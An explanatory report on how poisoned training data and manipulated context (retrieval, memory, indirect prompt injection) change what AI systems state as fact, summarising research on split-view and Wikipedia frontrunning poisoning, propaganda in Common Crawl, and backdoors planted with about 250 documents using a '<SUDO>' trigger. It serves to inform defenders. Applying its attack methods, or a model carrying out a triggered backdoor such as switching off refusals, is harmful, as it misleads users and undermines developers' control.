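# How poisoned training data and manipulated context change what AI systems report as true

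## Two routes by which false text reaches an AI answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers trained them further to answer questions and gave them tools to search the web, open documents and keep notes on earlier conversations.

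People now look up facts with AI assistants, which draw on text that strangers wrote. An assistant learns from some of this text during training and receives more while composing its answer. Anyone who can put false text in either place has some chance of changing what the assistant reports as true. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes the same distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a model already in use.

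### How a model comes to state facts

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Few developers disclose what that text is, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of the pretraining mix, which holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents, removed spam, adult sites, non-English text and duplicates until 9.7 billion remained, and then scored those for quality with an automatic classifier. None of the web filters they describe checks whether a statement is true.

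Models learn facts gradually. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each encounter with a fact slightly raises the probability that the model will state it, but forgetting then erodes part of the gain, so repetition matters. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found both correlational and causal evidence that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents it met in pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their progress then stalled, and they began to link individual names to birthplaces and employers only after the stall.

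After pretraining, the model is fine-tuned in smaller rounds of training that shape it into an assistant, using example answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for these rounds in Olmo 3, less than 1% of the pretraining text. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new individuals, the models' recall of the old ones quickly deteriorated. A model's learned knowledge is whatever it can state from training alone once it is finished.

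### What the assistant reads while it answers

A model's learned knowledge stops at the last crawl (31 December 2024 for Olmo 3) and is limited on obscure subjects, so developers let assistants look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question before the model answers. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made answers less dependent on how well the training data covered a subject.

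A model's context is all the text in its input, including retrieved passages, uploaded documents, results from other programs, and notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions. An agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, adds the result of each step to the context for the next. This text doesn't change the model's parameters, but the model receives it together with the developer's instructions as one stream. Vassilev and colleagues identify this mixing of instructions with other text as the flaw behind indirect prompt injection, in which a fetched page contains hidden commands, with or without false claims.

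### One question, and who could have written the text behind it

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether ashwagandha, a herbal supplement, is safe to take every day.

Long before the question was asked, a crawler copied pages on the subject for pretraining. Some came from medical reference sites. Others were retailers' product descriptions, health blogs and forum threads, which anyone able to publish a web page could have written. Members of the public can also edit Wikipedia and post on Reddit. After Olmo 3's main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues also trained it on a 100-billion-token mix of selected text, including 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit.

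Outsiders have less opportunity to plant false text in fine-tuning data. An example answer about supplements might come from a hired contractor or from an earlier user's conversation; *LLM Security* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's fine-tuning data included examples that users had submitted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but adds that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of tampering with the public web.

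When a shopper asks a question, the assistant searches the web and fetches a handful of pages, one of which a supplement seller may have posted the night before. If the shopper uploads a leaflet, its author's text enters the context. If the assistant queries a shop's product database, it reads a safety field that the seller filled in. And if its saved notes contain a line stating that the shopper's doctor has approved the product, that line may have come from a web page the assistant read weeks earlier rather than from the shopper.

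A sentence such as "trials have found no risk from daily use" could enter at any of these points. A single web page could enter at two of them, because the search tool may fetch it today and a crawler may copy it to train next year's model.

### Terms, and what attackers want

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a model's training data to change what the model later says or does. Context manipulation means deliberately corrupting the text a model reads while it answers. Vassilev and colleagues call the capability behind it "resource control", the ability to alter documents or web pages that the system will take in at run time. Many researchers use "poisoning" for both, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes planting a few false entries in a RAG database as a backdoor attack that needs no training. This report classes such an attack as context manipulation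 because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Strictly, a backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) defines this formally. The poisoned model responds to an ordinary input *x* as a clean model would, but responds to *g(x, t)*, the same input with the trigger *t* applied, as the attacker specified. The trigger can be a word, a random string, a style of writing or a grammatical pattern. Backdoors are hard to find because a tester who never includes the trigger sees only normal behaviour. Poisoning does not require a backdoor, however. Someone who wants every shopper to hear that ashwagandha is harmless needs only a model that repeats the claim whenever the subject comes up.

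Attackers mostly target what security researchers call integrity, meaning that the system keeps working but its output serves the attacker. They may want people to believe a false claim, such as a political rumour or a made-up safety record. They may also have a commercial aim, and Vassilev and colleagues list recommending fraudulent products among the uses of a compromised chatbot. Attackers can use the same methods to damage a rival's reputation, for instance by planting the claim that its capsules contain lead. Other attackers target availability, trying to make the system useless. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Users notice gibberish immediately but are much less likely to notice a fluent paragraph that is wrong about one supplement, so attacks that affect what people believe are also harder to catch.

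### How the two routes differ

| | Data poisoning | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| How long the effect lasts | While the model, or another model built on it, stays in use | While the system can still fetch the text or keeps it in memory |
| Who is affected | Potentially every user; with a backdoor, those whose input contains the trigger | People whose questions lead the system to the text |
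| How quickly it takes hold | After the next crawl, training run and release | As soon as the system reads the text |
| How to undo it | Retrain, or try to remove the influence from the parameters | Delete or block the text |

The effects of poisoning can fade if developers keep training the model on clean text. Souly and colleagues trained an open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when given a trigger, then continued with clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three such cases and declined to generalize from them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite attacks in which backdoors survived both a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Backdoors that survive in this way affect more people, because many companies build products on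 models that others trained.

The comparison of reach is less one-sided than the table suggests. A false line in one person's saved notes affects only that person, but a false page that ranks well in a search index can affect users of several competing assistants on the same day. A poisoned training set doesn't do that unless the companies share the data.

False text reaches an answer much more slowly through training data than through context. The web text in Olmo 3 ends in December 2024, and the paper describing the finished models dates from December 2025. A page published in January 2025 missed that training set and could only be included in a successor's. An attacker who poisons training data also can't control when the next crawl happens or which pages pass the filters.

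Poisoned training data looks much harder to repair than a false web page or stored note, which can be deleted once someone knows which one it is. One remedy is to retrain the model. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is small beside the largest commercial ones, took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. It used 1,024 specialised processors, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. The alternative is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples. Vassilev and colleagues explain that exact unlearning amounts to retraining, either from scratch or from a saved intermediate point, while approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters and gives weaker guarantees. All of these methods require someone to first find the poisoned documents among billions.

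Developers can counter a poisoned fact by having the assistant retrieve a correct source and answer from it. This works only when retrieval succeeds, because the false claim stays in the model's parameters and can return whenever the assistant answers without searching.

### Telling corruption from ordinary error

Most wrong answers have no attacker behind them. Language models produce plausible falsehoods of their own, which researchers call hallucinations, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this would happen even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their argument turns on a simpler task, that of deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge for this task: call a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

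err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv is the rate at which it misjudges statements when half are valid and half are random errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small as well. No pattern in the data reveals a stranger's birthday. The model therefore judges such statements badly, and by the inequality it must also generate many false ones.

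If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so later training rewards guessing.

Other wrong answers do come from text, but from text that nobody meant to be misleading. Writers make honest mistakes, and sources go out of date. The copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, for example, dates from March 2023, so a safety warning added in 2024 is missing from it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists noisy, outdated and contradictory training data among the ordinary causes of unsupported statements. On some topics, little reliable material exists, so poor sources dominate the search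 results (a data void).

The shopper has read that daily ashwagandha carries no risk. If that is wrong, the model may have guessed, or it may have repeated an old review article, a blogger's sincere opinion, or a page that a seller wrote to spread the claim. The shopper can see the same sentence in every case.

A few checks can help trace a false answer to its source. Repeating the question helps a little. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which suggests guessing. A consistent wrong answer suggests a source text, but an honest mistake copied across many websites would be just as consistent. Repeating the question with web search off hints at whether the claim came from the context or from learned knowledge. Finding the training documents behind a claim requires the training data, which is available for Olmo 3 and few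 other models. Even the document may not show whether the falsehood was deliberate, since a seller who believes a false claim can publish the same page as one who knows it is false.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that hospitals may mistake the effects of a model poisoned before purchase for an attack on the running system. Staff would then search incoming documents and prompts for a fault that lies in the model's parameters.

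## How planted text gets into training data

A supplement seller can publish a false claim in minutes. Before a model can learn from it, a crawler has to find and store the page, software has to extract the readable text, and that text has to pass filters that discard much of what the crawler collected. Planted text can fail at any of these steps, usually for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

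### From a web page to a training set

*Common Corpus* (2025) traces the usual mix of training data, a huge web crawl plus digitised sources such as books, back to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens. The latest publicly documented models were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

The crawl often comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) describes one crawl of 2.29 billion pages from 45.2 million hosts, including 636 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Yet the organisation's main crawl engineer, quoted in Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), called its share of existing addresses "very, very small". A planted page therefore has to be somewhere the crawler goes. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, or attract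 them with a sitemap that lists every page.

The crawler stores each page as the server sends it. It doesn't run JavaScript, which many sites use to load their content after a browser opens the page, so text loaded that way never reaches the archive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that this rules out automated advertising as a way to plant text, because the archived pages had empty slots where the adverts should have been. Extraction software then reduces each page to plain text and drops menus and other boilerplate.

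Next, developers remove duplicates, which limits what an attacker can gain by posting the same text many times. The size of this effect depends on the dataset. FineWeb, a large open dataset built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online can enter the training data once for every crawl that visits it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual sister dataset, and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave only 58 million.

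The remaining text goes through rule-based, language and quality filters. Graf and colleagues point out that these filters evaluate whole documents and don't separate an article from the comments beneath it. A false comment can pass because the article above it is well written.

Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. A model trains on planted text more often if the text's source gets more weight, so inclusion in the dataset doesn't by itself determine its influence.

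Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one kind of planted text, comments that automated accounts post under other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To measure them, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs, and ran the altered pages through the filters built for Olmo 3.

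| Step | What the planted comment needs | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | A page with a comment section | 3.4% |
| Extraction | To remain when software converts the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| Rule-based filters | A page of acceptable length, with little repetition and no blocked address | 28.8% |
| Language filter | A page that the classifier recognises as English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | A page that scores above the threshold for its topic | 47.1% |

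The product is about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data, but the comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. More usefully, they also calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset, the number that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Most failures occur because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would succeed about 4% of the time and need only around 6,300 attempts.

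These numbers may overstate the attacker's success. The team posted comments only on its own test copies of websites, to avoid harming real ones, so the estimate leaves out moderators and server-side spam protection. It also relies on a single set of filters. With those filters, though, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived, close to the 7.2% of pages with their natural comments.

### Expired domains and timed edits

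Someone who scatters comments can't know which pages will end up in a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to remove most of that uncertainty. Both exploited how maintainers distributed datasets at the time.

One method is called split-view poisoning. Maintainers of image datasets often publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Each user then downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. In the meantime some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address, so users download an image the maintainer never saw.

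Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for less than $60 a year. Older datasets were more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out in August 2022. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and by then 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. The researchers bought several domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only an error message. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

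The attacker can change the images in such a dataset but not the captions, which was still enough to make a model mislabel images. The team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label the team had picked for it.

The other method, frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but people who train models generally use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit made just before the snapshot stays in that copy permanently. English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady rate, so an attacker could work out when it would reach a given article:

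t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the published start time of the current snapshot, t₀,prev is the start time of the previous one, and t_prev is when the software copied the article for that previous snapshot. Predictions were mostly correct to within about 30 minutes. Using 18 months of edit records, the researchers then estimated how often an edit would arrive in time and survive until the software copied the article. They put the figure at 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

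Those percentages reflect only what the timing allows. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they acknowledge that edit limits and IP address bans would stop anyone from reaching such totals. Someone who wanted to change a few chosen articles wouldn't need to reach them, and could try again after each reversion.

Wikipedia's share of training data has fallen. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential 2018 language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset. Its share is far smaller in today's web-based datasets, although multilingual ones tend to rely on it more.

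The maintainers of six of the ten image datasets published cryptographic hashes after the researchers warned them. These are short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. The check stops split-view poisoning but also discards many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million images originally in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. Most of the mismatched images had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

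For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper objected that its attacks work only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Neither of their remedies is easy to apply to Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page against and no editors to revert false statements.

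### What an audit of Common Crawl found

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched that archive for known propaganda and published its findings in April 2026 as *Pravda in the pipeline*. The researchers began with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk with the help of AI tools.

In November 2024 the whole archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held roughly 40,000. The site's robots.txt file and sitemap lead crawlers straight to its articles. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software had also come to rate the domain as more valuable. Even so, the site was publishing articles much faster than the crawler was copying them.

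The 40,000 pages equal about 17 per million of the 2.29 billion pages in the November 2025 crawl alone. That overstates their share, because the 40,000 appears to be a running total over many crawls. DFRLab concludes that so much overt propaganda will "almost certainly" skew later models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone doesn't justify that much confidence, because it doesn't show how many of the pages survive filtering. Skewing is more plausible for narrow topics and smaller languages, where there is less other text to outweigh the propaganda.

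DFRLab then tested whether a model had been trained on propaganda of this kind. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that was pretrained but not fine-tuned as an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. If the model is given the opening of an article and produces the rest word for word, that article was almost certainly in its training data.

The researchers couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. They turned to older material, with mixed results:

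- An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word.
- Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 archived pages from 2023. The researchers recovered nothing from it.
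- Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, built its websites so that the articles load through JavaScript. Common Crawl had archived many of the pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text, and the model reproduced none of it.
- Glassbridge sites also carried paid press releases that don't depend on JavaScript. The model reproduced one of these almost verbatim, an announcement by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. It also recalled phone numbers and web addresses from others.

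The contrast between RT and Doppelgänger suggests that repetition matters more than the number of pages on a site. It could also mean that Meta's filters removed the Doppelgänger pages. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because a model may learn from an article that appeared once or twice in its training data without being able to recite it. A successful completion also doesn't prove that the text came through Common Crawl, because other websites copy RT articles and press releases, and the model may have learned the text from them.

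DFRLab acknowledges several limits. A page's presence in a crawl doesn't mean that any developer trained on it, and Meta does its own deduplication, filtering and quality scoring. The model was about two generations behind the leading systems when the audit appeared, and the researchers chose it because few large base models are public. The audit's results therefore show that state propaganda got into one large model before 2024, and that far more has since become available to later models.

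### State text in the datasets themselves

Li and colleagues studied datasets that had already been filtered, rather than raw crawls. They found that state media made up only 0.19% of the pages in English FineWeb in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Over the same period, the share of those state media pages that came from outlets with government-controlled content rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the recent change came from many independent broadcasters blocking crawlers while controlled outlets mostly did not. These percentages use 2025 judgements of state control for every year. With 2022 judgements, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

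The figures are very different for some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual dataset and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. More than half of those Uyghur pages came from controlled outlets.

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long stretches of wording that the Chinese state had written or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The wording had spread to other pages, so a filter that blocks official domains would miss most of the matching documents.

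The same team tested commercial models, whose training data is secret. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. Messing, a co-author, later reported substantially higher rates for newer models. The increase may reflect better recall of web text in general, since the newer models also completed more of the ordinary phrases used for comparison.

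Most of this text isn't data poisoning in the strict sense. Governments published it openly for human readers, and Waight and colleagues say its influence on models has so far probably been unintentional. Still, its presence shows that a lot of political text written for a purpose gets into training data.

Counts of this kind depend heavily on how researchers identify the sites. In his blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports nearly two million documents from Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl for 2024, far more than DFRLab found for the English site. But his counts begin in 2013, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known newspapers with "Pravda" (truth) in their names, so the search probably caught ordinary journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

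### Fine-tuning data, shared datasets and text written by models

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the web, so each example that a contractor or user supplies makes up a larger share of the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model using people's ratings of answers, among the stages that researchers have attacked. A group of raters could favour answers that contain a particular false claim. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which small amounts of politically slanted example answers shifted a model's positions, even on topics the examples didn't cover.

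Those experiments start with the bad examples already in place, so they don't show how an outsider would get them past a company's hiring, data checks and data selection. Companies publish little about any of these.

The review also distinguishes attackers who supply data from those who train the poisoned model themselves. Attackers in the second group don't need access to anyone else's dataset. They can publish a finished model and wait for others to build on it.

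Corrupted text in a shared dataset can spread to many models. The open datasets FineWeb and DCLM both consist entirely of text from Common Crawl, and many teams train on such collections instead of crawling the web themselves. Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern with images, where users rarely downloaded the largest datasets whole and instead used smaller collections that others had extracted from them. Their proposed defences assume that the maintainer is honest, but a maintainer whose systems had been broken into could send altered files to some users and clean ones to the rest. Publishing a dataset's filters also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues note that anyone can run the filters on a draft and revise it until it passes.

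Planted text can also get into training data through text written by other models, which is a newer route. Developers increasingly use one model to rewrite web pages or turn them into questions and answers, then train another model on the result, as the Olmo 3 team did with Reddit threads. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed much of the signal from strings meant to trigger gibberish and from attacks based on repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived with their meaning intact.

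The difference makes sense, because a model that restates a passage keeps its claims and drops meaningless strings. Rewriting also changes the wording, so a developer who later searches the training data for the planted sentence may not find it. Something similar can happen on the open web without a developer's involvement. If an assistant repeats a false claim about a supplement and someone posts the answer on a blog, a later crawl can collect the claim in new words, from a site with no connection to the seller.

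## How many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

Planted text that gets past every filter is still a tiny part of a model's training data. Until late 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that data. This made larger models seem safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more.

### The fixed-share assumption

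In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker controlled 100 million. They wrote the poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant. After pretraining, they used clean data to turn the models into assistants, first by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then by direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

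The team tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another or get a factual comparison wrong. All except the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect on the finished assistants. The gibberish attack was the strongest, spoiling up to 100% of answers to prompts containing the trigger. The team then reduced its share of the training data tenfold at a time, and it still had a clear effect down to 0.001%, or a million tokens.

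For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, which is a lot for one attacker to plant. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could plant enough through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the original OLMo models, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of the total. The argument no longer holds for Olmo 3, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the training mix, so even an attacker who rewrote every article would fall short of 0.1%.

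The experiment also couldn't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text mattered, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

### 250 documents in 72 models

Souly and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each combination's training data and trained every version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

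Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. For example, a trigger that switches off refusal cannot be tested on a pretrained model, because the model has not yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

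To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and random tokens score high. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish above 100, which means, loosely, that the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two averages. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

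The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves showing that the smallest model was slowest to learn. With 250 documents, its output began to deteriorate only about three quarters of the way through training, and the trigger ultimately raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. So 250 documents may be close to the minimum for the smallest model and more than enough for the others.

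The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so these made up 0.00016% of its training data. The last column below shows how many such documents an attacker would have needed to reach the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
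|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The two studies agree more closely when the poison is measured in tokens rather than documents. Souly and colleagues' attack failed at 168,000 tokens and worked at 420,000, while Zhang and colleagues' attack clearly worked at a million but not at 100,000. A document is also an arbitrary unit because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could get a single web page into the training data could make the page longer. The company argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any text included, and that its findings therefore help defenders more than attackers.

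### Why the number may matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models offset this by learning from fewer examples. Dilution also seems to have a weak effect by itself, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models each needed about the same number of poisoned documents even when the amount of clean data varied fourfold. One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against what it learned from the poisoned documents.

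The team looked more closely at dilution using Pythia, the open model family they taught to switch from English to German. Pythia's developers published saved copies from throughout training, so the team could resume training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

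The number of poisoned examples needed depended partly on how they were grouped. A model updates its parameters after each batch of training examples, and Pythia needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to make a certain number of updates on poisoned data to learn the hidden behaviour, so packing many examples into one update wastes some of them. If so, one very long page might have less effect than expected for its length, unless the training software splits it up and scatters the pieces.

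Another experiment tested whether a model that had already trained on more clean text was harder to poison. It used copies of Pythia from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into its 143,000-batch training run, and trained each copy on fully poisoned batches. All three switched language reliably after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250, although fully poisoned batches were an inefficient way to deliver them.

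A mathematical account of why dilution offers so little protection comes from Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. They studied a very simple classifier that sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each by a distance α in a chosen direction, which acts as the trigger, and labels them as members of the other class. A purely linear classifier registers only that the average position has shifted, and the attack's success depends on πα². A classifier that can learn a new feature from the data develops a detector for the trigger itself, and success depends on πα⁴. The trigger strength that an attacker needs is therefore

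α ∝ π^(−1/2) without feature learning, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) with it.

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, but the feature-learning one needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes in either case. Seddik and Seddik confirmed the difference on small image datasets but not on language models. Their result also doesn't imply that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough at every model size. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' experiment fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and by the feature-learning formula the attacker would still have needed a trigger about twice as strong.

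Some later work finds that the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning (2026)* reports that, in experiments with gibberish and language switching, a model's sensitivity to poisoning depended on its size and on how far training had progressed.

### The same question in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for researchers to repeat such tests many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, using the company's public fine-tuning service. When they taught it to switch to German, the attack needed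 between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

They also searched for a formula that would fit the GPT-3.5-turbo results and arrived at

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is safer to take from it only how weakly the size of the dataset matters.

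The number is constant only while the training settings stay the same. With a higher learning rate, which makes each parameter update larger, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples instead of 90. An outside attacker wouldn't know which rate a developer had chosen.

Other researchers have since confirmed that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they found higher minimums. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that in 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data.

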